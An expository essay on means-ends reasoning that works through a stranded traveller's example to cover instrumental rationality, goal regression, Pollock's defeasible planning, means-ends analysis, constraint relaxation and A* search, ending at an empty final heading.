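# Means-ends reasoning: how an agent finds, ranks and orders the means to its ends

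## Ends, means and agents that know only part of their world

Means-ends reasoning is the part of practical thought in which an agent starts from something it wants and works out how to get it. Philosophers have discussed it since Aristotle, usually as the theory of the practical syllogism or of instrumental rationality. Researchers in artificial intelligence study it to build programs that reach goals by choosing suitable actions. In both fields, an end is a state of affairs that an agent is trying to bring about, and a means is an action, tool or intermediate state that would help bring it about.

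Real agents never know everything they could do or everything that would follow, so they cannot just pick the best action. For example, a traveller is on a station platform at nine in the morning, and the railway has just cancelled her train. Her end is to be at a meeting in another town by noon. She can think of a coach, a taxi, a hire car and a slower train on a different line. She does not know whether the coach has seats left or how bad the traffic is, and it has not occurred to her that a colleague is about to drive to the same meeting with an empty seat.

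### Ends, subgoals and plans

Philosophers mostly use "means" for actions, though the everyday examples are tools and resources, and an action need not cause an end to be a means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives a range of cases. Flicking a switch causes a room to light up. Playing one measure is part of playing the sonata. Registering for a conference meets a precondition of attending it, and vaccination prevents an illness that might have spoiled the school year. An action can be a means even if it has only some chance of helping. Some writers use "end" for an action (lighting the room) and others for the resulting state (the room's being lit). The second use suits an agent who is comparing several routes, because the result stays the same while the actions vary.

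What is an end in one setting may be a means in another, as Hughes, Kroes and Zwart (2007), in *A semantics for means-end relations*, point out. The traveller wants to be at the coach station by half past nine, but only because the coach would take her to the meeting. That makes it an instrumental goal, or subgoal: a goal she pursues because it helps achieve another. The meeting is probably instrumental as well, since she is going there to close a sale. A terminal goal is one that an agent wants for its own sake, and the chain stops there. (Some instrumental goals, such as having money, serve almost any terminal goal.)

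People usually handle this distinction without effort. For example, they don't drive to the supermarket for chocolate they know is gone. But the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gives this example in his post *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, finds that the same people get confused when they discuss goals in the abstract. One source of confusion is that people can mistake an instrumental value for a terminal one when the two reliably occur together. In *Means and ends*, Gloor (2015) recommends thought experiments that separate the two, such as imagining a rare rodent species whose disappearance would affect nothing else and asking whether biodiversity still seems worth protecting.

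A plan is an intention to start a sequence of actions later. It can be incomplete when the agent adopts it, and it can contain conditions, such as taking the coach if there is a seat and otherwise taking a taxi. In *Decision Support for Practical Reasoning*, Girle, Hitchcock and colleagues distinguish policies as a type of plan that an agent carries out whenever certain conditions hold, such as crossing a street only when it is safe.

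### Choosing an end, finding a means, acting

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* defines its subject as the capacity to settle, by reflection, what one is to do. This includes both deliberation, used here to mean deciding which end to pursue, and means-ends reasoning, which is working out how to reach an end the agent already has. (Aristotle used "deliberation" differently, holding that it is about means.) The traveller deliberates when she wonders whether the meeting is still worth the trouble, and she reasons about means when she looks up coaches.

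The line between the two is not sharp. Girle and colleagues describe an intermediate activity called specification. For example, someone who plans to eat lunch settles on ham and cheese on rye, which is more a decision about what lunch will be than a way of getting it. They credit the philosopher Henry Richardson with explaining how a rational agent can reason this way even about things it wants for their own sake.

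Finding a plan is also different from carrying it out. Philosophers disagree about whether practical reasoning ends in a belief about what one ought to do, an intention, or the action itself. The philosopher John Pollock built the difference between planning and acting into OSCAR, his architecture for an artificial rational agent. As Girle and colleagues explain it, a primitive desire in OSCAR is a goal that the agent has adopted, and it can trigger planning. Plans are often partial, so instrumental desires direct further planning to the missing parts. A present-tense desire to act then starts the action at a certain time. A program that only proposes plans to people does not need present-tense desires, because its users carry out the plans.

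### From an end to a decision

David Hitchcock, one of the philosophers in that group, has also set out what a complete piece of reasoning from end to means would contain. It begins with an intention to bring about some goal and adds five premises:

1. The means in question would immediately contribute to achieving the goal.
2. The goal is achievable.
3. The means is permissible.
4. No alternative means is preferable.
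5. The side effects do not outweigh the benefits of achieving the goal.

The conclusion is a decision to bring about the means. If the agent cannot do this directly, the means becomes the new goal and the reasoning starts again, until the agent reaches a step it can take.

The traveller might reason that the ten o'clock coach would take her to the right town, that she can still make the meeting, that nothing forbids the coach, that the taxi costs far more, and that a sale is worth a dull morning on the motorway. So she decides to be on the coach. She cannot do that directly, so being on the coach becomes her next goal. To achieve it she needs to buy a ticket, and to buy a ticket she takes out her phone.

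An agent that applies the scheme repeatedly can choose a means to a subgoal that defeats the original goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from Ryan Millsap in which Kenny has reason to bake both a loaf of bread and a cake. Baking a loaf is a means to that end, and baking a giant loaf is a good way of baking a loaf, but it uses all the flour and leaves none for the cake. At every round, the agent therefore has to check side effects against the original goal as well as the current subgoal.

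The premise that no other means is preferable is the hardest to establish, because the agent has to know what the other means are and how they compare. Someone standing on a platform seldom knows this. Hitchcock accepts that limited resources can justify cutting the reasoning short.

### Why there is usually more than one way

An agent has alternatives to compare only when an end has more than one means. Textbook examples often give just one. In an example from the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, a man wants to make a hut habitable, it won't become habitable unless he heats it, and therefore he must heat it. Such examples are too simple, according to *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci, 2022). Someone who wants a parcel open can open it by ripping the cardboard, cutting the tape with a knife or using scissors, so none of these is necessary.

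Hughes and colleagues state the difference precisely using a logic that computer scientists use to reason about programs. Let *w* be the current state of the world, α an action, and φ a statement that is true when the agent has reached its end. The logic assigns to α the set of states that might result from doing α in *w*.

- α is a weakly sufficient means to φ if φ is true in at least one of those states. Doing α may bring about the end. In symbols, ⟨α⟩φ.
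- α is a sufficient means if there is at least one such state and φ is true in all of them. The agent can do α, and doing it will bring about the end. In symbols, [α]φ ∧ ⟨α⟩⊤.
- α is a necessary means if the end is attainable and every weakly sufficient means to it involves doing α along the way.

Their example is a starter at a footrace whose pistol is unloaded and sometimes misfires. Loading and then firing is necessary, since nothing else in the example starts the race, but it is only weakly sufficient because the pistol may misfire. The requirement that the agent can do α excludes impossible actions, which would otherwise count as sufficient for everything. The definitions still allow some irrelevant actions. If someone flips a light switch thirty times just before dawn, the sun will be up by the time they finish, so the flipping counts as a sufficient means to daylight. Hughes and colleagues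 discuss a partial repair but leave the full one open.

By this test nothing on the traveller's list is necessary, because she could leave out either the coach or the taxi and still get there. She only needs to take one of the means that might work. If there are finitely many of them, α₁ to α*ₖ*, then "α₁ or α₂ or … or α*ₖ*" is itself a necessary means, but knowing this gives her almost no help in deciding what to do.

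Her situation is the normal one, because most ends specify a result and say little about how it should come about. A claim of necessity is also hard for an agent with partial knowledge to defend, since it covers every route to the end, including those that the agent has never thought of. And a necessary means may achieve very little. In a case from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate can review a book only if he accepts the commission, but even if he accepts he is very unlikely to write the review. (Whether having an end obliges anyone to take the means to it is a separate question.)

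### A means for whom?

Those definitions concern what would in fact happen in *w*, but an agent has to judge with much less information. To describe how it does so, van Berkel and colleagues call an action of type Δ an instrument for φ, for a given agent at a given moment, if Δ has led to φ for that agent at least once in the past and the agent now expects Δ to lead to φ in the immediate future.

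The same action can therefore be a means for one person and not for another. A knife is not a suitable parcel-opener for someone who is uncomfortable with knives, and a hire car is no use to a traveller who cannot drive. Two equally able people can also differ if only one of them has made the journey by coach before. One person's judgment can change too. A traveller who made the journey by coach last month no longer expects the coach to get her there if she heard this morning that the drivers are on strike.

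The definition also allows for grades. An instrument is excellent if it has always worked so far. One instrument is better than another if it has a higher success ratio:

success ratio = successes ÷ (successes + failures)

A failure here means that the agent expected the action to work and it did not. The ratio alone can rank actions badly. An action that worked on its only trial scores 1, which puts it above an action that worked 999 times in 1,000 and scores 0.999. Van Berkel and colleagues therefore compare an action with others only after it has been tried some minimum number of times.

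These judgments are still not arbitrary, since an agent can check, for example, whether the coach arrived on time on the last five occasions. But they are always open to revision, because the agent is using a record of past trips to decide about a future one.

The definition's main weakness is that it requires a past success. A traveller who has never taken a coach cannot count the coach as an instrument, even if she has read the timetable carefully. A second version of the definition helps a little by counting the successes of other agents. Van Berkel and colleagues leave for future work the advice, education and theory that people rely on when they do something for the first time. Their "candidate instrument", an action that has already worked at least once, is therefore narrower than a candidate means in the ordinary sense, which is any means that the agent has thought of but not yet chosen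 or tried.

### Does the agent need to know what the end is good for?

The philosopher Rory O'Connell argues in *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought* (2024) that agents' reasons for acting help to settle what counts as the right means to an end. He rejects the assumption that this is a question of fact once the end is fixed, because it doesn't explain how agents identify the right means. His examples come from his earlier dissertation, *The Efficacy of the Good* (2018).

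Classic blue denim is not a means to making jeans for a televised fashion contest, but it may be exactly right if the jeans are a present for a friend who likes simple clothes and fancies himself a bit of a cowboy. Similarly, a cook can break eggs by hitting them on the side of the bowl, but that is the wrong method if the yolks must stay whole, or if the breakfast is meant to surprise a partner in the next room. The descriptions "make jeans" and "break eggs" leave open what would count as success, which only the point of the action settles. O'Connell concludes that an agent must see its final ends as good in order to work out means to them. He argues that desire alone is not enough, because someone cannot learn what doing a thing consists in from the bare fact that they want to do it.

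O'Connell argues that even soldiers who climb a hill under orders, without knowing why, rely on some idea of what a squadron is for. They know that everyone should arrive with their equipment, and that they shouldn't cartwheel up.

A natural reply is that the ends in these examples are just badly described. If the end is stated in full (eggs broken, yolks whole, no noise), the facts determine which actions achieve it. The philosopher John McDowell holds a view of this kind. He thinks that the end comes from outside the reasoning, and that knowledge of means is ordinary knowledge of what reliably causes what. O'Connell objects that, on this view, the reasoning uses "breaking eggs" in two senses. The phrase includes a purpose when it describes the cook's intention but not when it appears in a causal generalisation, so the generalisation is not about the cook's end.

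The reply looks stronger on the narrow question. Given the full description, a person with no interest in breakfast could tell which method meets it. But somebody has to supply that description, and nobody writes out every condition in advance. The traveller, for example, may have to decide whether joining by video counts as reaching the meeting. Perhaps it does if she is only going to present some figures, but it doesn't if the client wants to meet her in person before signing. She can't settle this from facts about trains or video links, so she has to go back to why she wanted to be there. Even so, she is consulting the next end up the chain, the sale, and she can do that without any view about what is good in itself.

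### Four kinds of ignorance

Even when her end is specified, the traveller does not know what her actions will do. The coach may arrive at half past eleven or sit in traffic until one. Hughes and colleagues treat this as the ordinary case. In their logic, an action leads to a set of possible states, which they say may need to be limited to outcomes one could reasonably expect. For example, a bullet could kill a seagull by ricocheting off a church bell, but nobody would seriously consider that a way of killing seagulls.

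She also doesn't know everything about the present. Van Berkel and colleagues mention a driver who turns the ignition key without knowing that the battery is dead. The driver knows what the key normally does but is mistaken about the state of the car. Similarly, the ten o'clock coach may already be full without her knowing it. This sort of ignorance is often the easiest to fix, because the fact is already settled and she might learn it with a phone call.

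The colleague with the empty seat is missing from the traveller's list of options. This is called unawareness, and it differs from rejecting an option or rating it too low. Hughes and colleagues treat an end that only an unnamed action could attain as unattainable, because it is hard to see how anyone reasons about actions they cannot describe. That simplification is sensible for a logic, but an agent that followed it would sometimes give up on an end it could have attained.

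Finally, she does not know how long to spend thinking. Every minute she spends comparing routes leaves her less time before noon, and she cannot tell in advance whether five more minutes would turn up anything better. Pollock took such limits into account in his theory of rational agents. An agent could in principle find out by experiment which kinds of situation it likes, but that takes too long. Human beings have a faster method, which is to imagine the situation and notice whether they like it. The traveller has no equally quick way of finding out how long to go on searching, and working it out also takes time.

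## Finding means by working backward from the goal

The traveller will usually find a means more quickly by starting from the meeting and working back, as in Hitchcock's scheme, to something she can do now. If she starts instead with what she can do from the platform, she has many options, such as buying a newspaper, ringing her sister or walking down to the river, and almost none of them lead to the meeting.

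Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* describes deliberation as working backward from an end. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, but takes that end for granted and considers how to reach it. If several means would do, he looks for the easiest and best. If only one would, he asks how to bring it about. He stops when he reaches a "first cause", which he discovers last and does first. In Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, for example, a physician reasons that health requires a uniform state of the body, that this state requires warmth, and that he can produce warmth by rubbing.

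The search can also fail. If a plan needs money and the person cannot get any, Aristotle says they give up. But he counts what friends can do for us, such as a colleague giving us a lift, as in a sense within our own power. He also excludes questions that people settle by looking, such as whether this thing is bread, because otherwise they would deliberate forever. He doesn't explain how the physician first thinks of warmth.

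### Means-ends analysis

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon developed a computer program called the General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon (1958) described in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. The program used means-ends analysis to find actions. It compared the present state with the goal and chose an action that would reduce the difference.

Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, describes the method as two procedures that call each other. The first turns the current state into the goal state. It compares the two states, picks the most important difference, sets the subgoal of removing it, and repeats until no difference remains. The second removes a given difference. It looks for a relevant operator, an action that changes one state into another, and compares the operator's preconditions with the current state. If all the preconditions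 hold, the solver applies the operator. If one does not, the gap is a new difference, and removing it becomes another subgoal.

In an example from Newell and Simon that Anderson quotes, a parent wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can change. The car won't start without a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries. The staff there don't know that the parent needs one, but the parent could tell them by telephone.

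The program needed a table that linked each kind of difference to the operators that reduce it, and its programmers supplied that table in advance. The traveller's might look like this:

| Difference | Operator | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| She is in the wrong town | Ride the ten o'clock coach | Being at the coach station by ten, with a ticket |
| She is in the wrong town | Take a taxi | A free taxi and the fare |
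| She is in the right town but the wrong place | Walk | Enough time |
| She has no ticket | Buy one by phone | A seat left on the coach and a charged phone |
| Her phone is flat | Plug it in at the station café | A free socket |

With this table, the loop runs as follows:

1. She compares where she is with where she wants to be. The largest difference is that she is in the wrong town.
2. The table gives the coach and the taxi for that difference. She tries the coach because it is cheaper.
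3. For the coach, she has to be at the coach station by ten with a ticket. She is on a railway platform without one, so she has two new differences to remove.
4. She takes the ticket first. She could buy one by phone, but her phone is flat, so charging it becomes a subgoal.
5. The café has a free socket. Nothing else stands in the way, so this is a step she can take now.
6. Once the phone works she buys the ticket, walks to the coach station and boards the coach.

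If the café had no socket, she would go back to step 4 and look for another way to get a ticket. If she found none, she would go back to step 2 and try the taxi. She can work through all this in her head before she acts, or plug in the phone as soon as she reaches step 5. Anderson explains that the theory allows for both.

She starts with the largest difference because it decides which of the smaller ones matter. A traveller who began with the flat phone might spend ten minutes in the café and then take a taxi from the rank outside, which she could have done without a phone.

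The table is also the method's main limit, because the traveller can pick only from actions she has already connected with a difference. She hasn't connected "wrong town" with her colleague's empty seat, so she won't find that option however carefully she runs the loop.

### Goal regression and the and-or tree

Goal regression is a close relative of means-ends analysis that starts from the goal alone, without first measuring how far away it is. Pollock (1998), in *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*, builds it from what he calls planning-conditionals. Each has the form

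(A/C) ➤ G

which means that doing action A in circumstances C will achieve goal G. To plan for G, an agent looks for conditionals that end in G. When it finds one, it makes C a subgoal and plans for that. When it has a plan for C, it adds A to the end. The process stops at conditions that are already true, for which the plan is to do nothing.

Working backward from the goal can save a lot of work. Suppose an agent can do ten things at every point and needs a four-step plan. Searching forward, it may have to go through 10⁴ = 10,000 sequences. If only three actions would produce any given condition, and each has a single precondition, searching backward leaves 3⁴ = 81. Searching backward saves less work, or even takes more than searching forward, when an end can come about in many ways and the agent can do few things now.

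Most actions have more than one precondition. In Pollock's example, someone who wants to light a fire by striking a match needs both a match and tinder. One action rarely provides both, so the agent has to plan for each separately and then merge the plans.

Working backward therefore produces two kinds of branching. An end may have alternative means, any one of which would do, and a means may have joint requirements, all of which must hold. An and-or tree records both. Part of the traveller's looks like this:

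- Be at the meeting by noon: *any one of*
  - ride the ten o'clock coach: *all of*
    - be at the coach station by ten (she can walk)
    - hold a ticket: *any one of*
      - buy it by phone
      - buy it from the driver
  - take a taxi: *all of*
    - find a free taxi
    - have the fare

The agent has solved an "or" point when it has solved at least one branch below it, and an "and" point when it has solved every branch. It can count the plans in a tree by adding the branches' counts at each "or" and multiplying them at each "and". The coach gives 1 × 2 = 2 plans and the taxi gives one, so this tree contains three.

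The tree also shows how serious a setback is. If the driver doesn't sell tickets, the traveller can still buy one by phone. If she can't reach the coach station by ten, she can't take the coach, and any time she spent on the ticket was wasted. In his passage, Aristotle covers the "or" when he mentions several possible means, but he doesn't discuss an end that needs two things at once, which causes most of the trouble in planning.

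### Why an agent cannot always check its plan first

Two plans can each work alone but fail together, because one undoes a condition the other depends on. Pollock calls this destructive interference. The traveller's plan for getting a ticket includes charging her phone at the café, and her plan for getting to the coach station is to walk. If the phone takes half an hour to charge, she may no longer have time for the walk. A step threatens a plan if it could make a condition false before another step that depends on it has been carried out.

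Most planning programs of the time ruled out interference before accepting the merged plan. Pollock argues that an agent in an open world can't do this.

To rule out interference, a planner has to know whether any of its steps would, in the circumstances, destroy a condition that it needs. A conventional planning program can look this up, because someone has given it a complete list of what each action does. An agent that has to get by in a complex environment has no such list. It works out the consequences of its actions as it goes, from knowledge that is still growing, and sometimes it has to go and find something out. (Pollock's example is an agent that needs to know the time and has to walk into the next room to look at the clock.)

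Suppose the agent reasons only by deduction in first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", which is simpler than real reasoning about the world. Even then, the set of things that follow from its beliefs is in general *recursively enumerable* but not *recursive*. A set is recursive if some procedure can determine, in finite time, whether any given item belongs to it. If a set is only recursively enumerable, a procedure can list its members one by one, so it will eventually confirm any item that belongs but may never rule out one that doesn't.

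If two plans interfere with each other, an agent that searches for long enough will find the conflict. If they don't, it may search forever, and it can never conclude that the plans are compatible just because it has found no conflict so far. Pollock proves more generally that if the set of planning-conditionals is recursively enumerable but not recursive, no procedure can list all and only the correct pairs of problem and solution. In *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, he concludes from this that a planner that insists on ruling out threats before it merges plans may never finish.

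Pollock's remedy is to make conclusions about plans defeasible, meaning that the agent accepts them for now and withdraws them if it finds a reason to. He thinks people already plan this way. They assume that two plans are compatible, watch for conflicts, and act when the time comes if they haven't found any. He defends acting without certainty by arguing that an agent that demanded it could never complete and execute any of its plans.

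This changes the loop in several places. The traveller merges her two plans straight away and treats the result as her plan. While walking to the café, she keeps looking for clashes and notices that a full charge would make her miss the coach. She withdraws the plan and tries to repair it. One kind of repair reorders the steps, but that doesn't help here because charging takes just as long whenever she does it. Another kind, which planning researchers call confrontation, adds a step that removes the condition under which the damage would occur. She will be late only if she waits for a full battery, so she decides to unplug the phone after five minutes. The repaired plan is also provisional, because there may be another clash she hasn't noticed.

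Inquiry also becomes part of planning. The agent may have to ring the coach company to find out whether it has seats left, and to do that she must also plan how to get its phone number. Pollock's agent may therefore have to act in order to find out what the chain of means is, whereas Aristotle's doctor seems to work out the whole chain before acting on it.

The theorem rules out a general procedure for every plan, but many particular plans are easy to check. It also doesn't apply where someone can list every consequence in advance, as in a board game. Pollock accepts this, and says that planning programs have mostly had practical applications in such well-behaved settings. His planner in OSCAR produces much the same plans as conventional planners when the list is complete. When it isn't, he says, conventional planners return nothing, while OSCAR still returns the same plans provisionally.

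The theorem is stronger than necessary to show that a traveller with a coach to catch must plan provisionally, since a check for clashes that took three days would be as useless to her as one that never ended. Pollock's argument also shows that a faster mind would not solve the problem in general. It leaves open how long she should look for clashes when she still has time.

### When the first step leads away from the goal

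Means-ends analysis chooses actions that reduce a difference between the current state and the goal, so it should have trouble when the right action increases one. For example, a traveller at a railway station may need to walk north to catch a coach to a meeting in a town to the south. Walking to the coach station takes her further from the meeting.

A simpler method called hill climbing fails here. A hill climber always picks the action whose result most resembles the goal, so it would not walk north. The full loop works because reaching the coach station is now a subgoal, and walking north brings her closer to it. An agent that sets subgoals can usually find a detour when it needs one to meet a precondition.

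The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that psychologists have used for decades, shows this more exactly. It has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs the shortest solution takes seven moves. It begins like this:

1. Move the small disc to the goal peg.
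2. Move the middle disc to the spare peg.
3. Move the small disc from the goal peg to the spare peg.
4. Move the large disc to the goal peg.

The third move removes the only disc from the goal peg, which looks like a step backward to a player who counts the discs there. A player who starts from the largest difference reasons that the large disc has to reach the goal peg, so the peg must be empty and the small disc is in the way.

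Anderson reports that people do reason like this. In a study by the psychologist David Neves, one participant explained that disc 4 had to go to the third peg, but disc 3 was in the way. Disc 3 therefore had to go to the second peg, where disc 1 was in the way, so disc 1 had to move first. But Anderson says that people, like hill climbers, are also very reluctant to follow a path that leads for a while to states less like the goal. He doesn't regard this reluctance as foolish, because moving towards the goal works for most problems. Other animals have similar trouble, and the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler studied how various species coped when they could reach a goal only by an indirect route.

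*Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling* describes an experiment that compared adults with prefrontal lobe damage to a control group on Tower of Hanoi puzzles of increasing difficulty. According to the paper, the patients had a specific difficulty when a subgoal conflicted with the goal, especially when they had to make a move that seemed to lead away from the goal. This suggests that accepting such a move takes more than the ability to compare two states, although such damage can affect much else.

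The same paper uses a computer model to separate this difficulty from the length of the solution. It simulates three puzzles with the same final position, one that takes three moves and two that take seven. The seven-move puzzle with more counterintuitive moves is harder to solve than the other, especially for a solver that judges closeness to the goal by appearance.

Some detours are harder because subgoals give less guidance. In a well-known river-crossing puzzle, three hobbits and three orcs have to cross in a boat that holds two, and orcs must never outnumber hobbits on a bank where there are hobbits. After five crossings of the shortest solution, two hobbits and two orcs are on the far bank, and somebody has to bring the boat back. A hobbit can't return alone because the two orcs would outnumber the hobbit left behind, and an orc can't return alone because there would then be two orcs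 and only one hobbit on the near bank. The only legal trip that doesn't undo the previous one takes a hobbit and an orc back together.

The subgoal of returning the boat explains why someone must go back, but a player who counts heads sees half of the progress disappear and may well conclude that the mistake came earlier. Anderson notes that on some puzzles people look like plain hill climbers because the moves don't have the kind of prerequisites that lead to subgoals. What they need then is a better measure of closeness than a head count. (One way to get such a measure is to solve an easier version of the puzzle.)

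### Working backward with a small memory

Subgoals help with detours, but the solver has to remember them. Neves's participant was holding a stack of subgoals in mind, moving disc 1 in order to move disc 3, and disc 3 in order to move disc 4. Herbert Simon discussed how hard such stacks are to remember. Anderson and Nicholas Kushmerick found that the time people take to make a move in the Tower of Hanoi correlates strongly with the number of subgoals they have to set before it.

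Cheyette, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose*, studied how people choose which part of a problem to work on when they can't hold all of it in mind. They used the computer game Minesweeper, in which a numbered square gives the number of mines in the squares around it and the player deduces where the mines are. Their model of a player takes up one numbered clue at a time and keeps a list of the arrangements of mines that are still possible. For *v* squares there are 2*ᵛ* arrangements in all, and if *a* of them are still possible, the list takes up

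log₂ C(2*ᵛ*, *a*) bits,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This grows fast. If four squares hold two mines between them, six arrangements are possible and the list takes about 13 bits. With five squares and two mines there are ten arrangements, and the list takes about 26. When a list exceeds the model's limit, the model drops arrangements at random, and it can then make false deductions because it has forgotten a possibility.

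The model also keeps track of how much it is likely to forget. Before taking up another clue, it estimates

value = information gained − β₁ × information lost by forgetting − β₂ × time spent,

where β₁ and β₂ are weights that the researchers fit to the data. Clearing its memory and starting somewhere else has a value of zero. So it tends to abandon a part of the board when the next clue there would probably cost more than it gives.

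In the first experiment, 103 participants (after exclusions) solved squares in an order the researchers had chosen. For half of the boards, the order was designed to put more strain on memory. Only some participants could see the squares they had already dealt with. On the harder order, participants were less accurate at the start. Hiding the earlier results made no significant difference at first, but participants who couldn't see them became less accurate as the game went on. So a solver can reduce the strain on memory either by taking the parts in a good order or by keeping finished results visible.

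In the second experiment, 55 people chose their own order. They could see the numbers only through a three-by-three window of squares, which they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could tell what each person was working on. The model fitted best with a memory limit of 13.8 bits, just enough for the four squares above. Giving it unlimited memory worsened its predictions far more than any other change, followed by removing its ability to account for its own forgetting. Its predictions were fairly accurate for when people would first solve a given square (a correlation of 0.75) and less accurate for how long they would look at it (0.54).

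These results concern deduction on a board where every necessary fact is available, so they apply only indirectly to someone planning a journey. The figure of 13.8 bits comes from fitting one model to one game, and Cheyette and colleagues have not yet tested the model with uncertain evidence. Still, the traveller's and-or tree also grows with every requirement she adds, and she can keep it manageable in a similar way. She can settle the ticket, keep the confirmation on her phone, and stop thinking about the ticket while she works out the walk.

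## Finding means by setting constraints aside

The traveller's tree held only three plans because it left out most of the details. She also has to choose a way of paying, a street to walk down, a time to ring the client, what to carry and what to eat. Suppose she has twenty such choices, each with three options, and can combine them freely. That gives her

3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401

complete plans. An agent that tested a thousand a second would need about forty days to get through them. With ten more choices it would need more than six thousand years.

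Testing plans at random works only if good plans are common. If two of the three options work at every choice, about one plan in 3,300 succeeds, and a patient agent could find one by chance. If only one option works at each choice, just one of the 3.5 billion plans succeeds.

Most constraints involve only a few choices. The essay *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory* gives the example of reaching an airport an hour before take-off. This depends on when the traveller arrives and when the plane leaves, but not directly on whether she packs a toothbrush. If her twenty choices had three options each and fell into ten pairs that didn't affect each other, she could settle each pair separately and would have to test at most 10 × 3² = 90 combinations. Real problems rarely divide so neatly, but they often come close enough for this to help.

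### A search that accepts many different goals

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), John Wentworth (johnswentworth) argues that people mostly plan by narrowing down the options step by step. Many people instead picture search as "babble and prune", which means thinking up whole plans and throwing out the bad ones. Someone who needs groceries might reason that there are shops everywhere, so the choice of shop can wait. Their calendar is nearly full, so they look for a free slot first. Then they remember that frozen food has to go straight home, and pick a slot at the end of the day. Each thought rules out a huge number of plans without examining them individually.

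Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal or problem from a fairly wide class and returns a plan that achieves the goal or does well on it. The process is retargetable, because giving it a different goal makes it produce a different plan. It can also call itself on a smaller problem. For example, a route-finder looking for a way from Los Angeles to Seattle can use the same procedure to get from Los Angeles to Sacramento. The process need not solve every possible problem, and it covers only planning, not gathering information or carrying out the plan.

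One might object that the babbling has only moved down a level. Leon Lang pointed out in a comment on Wentworth's post that a computer that lists the open shops still has to search a database of shops. Wentworth replied that babble is fine once the subproblem is small, and that most of the work is in breaking the big problem into small ones. The arithmetic above supports him, since nine combinations are far easier to check than 3.5 billion.

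### Dropping constraints and putting them back

Constraint relaxation is a general way of making a problem smaller. The agent ignores most of the constraints, solves what is left, and uses the answer to guide its search for a full solution. For the traveller it might go like this:

1. She lists her constraints. She must arrive by noon, have a ticket, bring a case of samples and eat something.
2. She keeps only the constraint that will be hardest to meet, which is arriving by noon.
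3. She solves this easier problem. The coach, the taxi and the hire car would all arrive in time, but the slow train would not. She provisionally picks the coach.
4. She restores the other constraints one at a time, keeping the coach fixed. She can buy the ticket by phone and a sandwich at the café.
5. She repairs whatever doesn't fit. If the case is too big for the coach, she first looks for a small change, such as leaving half the samples behind. If there isn't one, she goes back to step 3 and considers the taxi.

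*Relaxation-Based Search* calls a constraint taut if the agent has to deal with it at the start, and slack if the agent can safely leave it until later. Getting to the airport is slack for someone who could take a train, a taxi or their own car. Getting a seat on a plane just before Christmas is taut. Someone who treats it as slack, and turns up at the airport on 22 December to ask what flights there are, will probably have to scrap the whole plan.

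This is why the essay recommends starting with the hardest part. If a holiday budget is $1,000 and the flights cost $800, a hotel booking made before checking flights will probably be useless. This advice depends on the agent knowing which part is hardest. If it doesn't, starting with a part that looks easy can be better, because working on it yields information.

An agent can also find out which constraints are taut by looking at how crude solutions fail. The essay's example is putting an object into orbit without a big rocket. One could lift it with a weather balloon, drop it from an enormously tall tower, fire it from a gun or fling it from a spinning tether. The balloon and the tower both get the object to space, but it then falls back down. Height is therefore fairly easy, and the hard part is going sideways fast enough to stay up, so the next round of ideas can concentrate on sideways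 speed.

None of this explains how an agent should divide a problem into constraints. As Lang also noted, "relax the problem" is a clear instruction only to someone who already has a sensible way of describing problems. The traveller can drop the samples from her list and restore them later only because she thought of them as a separate item.

### A maze without walls

A relaxed problem can also supply an estimate. In Wentworth's example, someone looking for the way out of a maze ignores all the walls. The shortest path is then a straight line to the exit, and its length roughly indicates how far there is to go. The searcher uses this straight-line distance as a heuristic, trying the squares closer to the exit first.

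On a grid where one can move only up, down, left or right, the length of the shortest path if there are no walls is the number of columns plus the number of rows still to cross. This is called the Manhattan distance. In the small maze below, S is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall.

```
.  .  .  .  .
S  .  #  .  G
.  .  #  .  .
```

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths with the help of such an estimate. For each square *n* that it has reached but not yet explored from, it calculates

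*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g*(*n*) is the number of steps taken to reach *n* and *h*(*n*) is the estimated number remaining. It always continues from the square with the lowest total.

At S the total is 0 + 4 = 4. The square to the right also scores 1 + 3 = 4, so A* goes there first, and the wall blocks it. Every other square it can reach scores 6. It may check the two squares below before it tries the top row, but from there each step toward G adds one to *g* and takes one from *h*, so the total stays at 6. When A* reaches G, with a score of 6 + 0, no other square has a lower score, so it stops, and the six-step route it has found is the shortest.

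A* can stop there because its estimate is admissible, meaning that it never exceeds the true remaining distance. Suppose the best route has length *C\** and A* is about to accept a longer one. Some square *n* on the best route is still waiting to be explored, and A* has already found the shortest way to reach it. Because *h*(*n*) is no more than the true remaining distance, *f*(*n*) is at most *C\**. That is lower than the score of the route A* is about to accept, so A* would have continued from *n* instead.

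An estimate that is too high can make an agent miss the best route. Suppose the traveller has found a complete plan that takes 140 minutes. She could also walk 20 minutes to the coach station and finish the journey in another 100 minutes. If she guesses 130 minutes for the part after the walk, the total is 150, so she accepts the slower plan without checking the coach. Any guess of 100 minutes or less would have made her check it.

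Relaxation produces admissible estimates automatically. Removing walls leaves every old path open and may add new ones, so the shortest path without walls can't be longer than the shortest path with them. The estimate also has to be informative, since guessing zero everywhere is admissible but gives the search no direction. A useful relaxation drops enough constraints to make the problem easy while keeping those that matter most.

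The guarantee doesn't cover the five-step procedure above. Because the traveller commits to a coach and then patches the plan, she may end up with a workable journey that is worse than one she never considered.

### Do heuristics depend on the goal?

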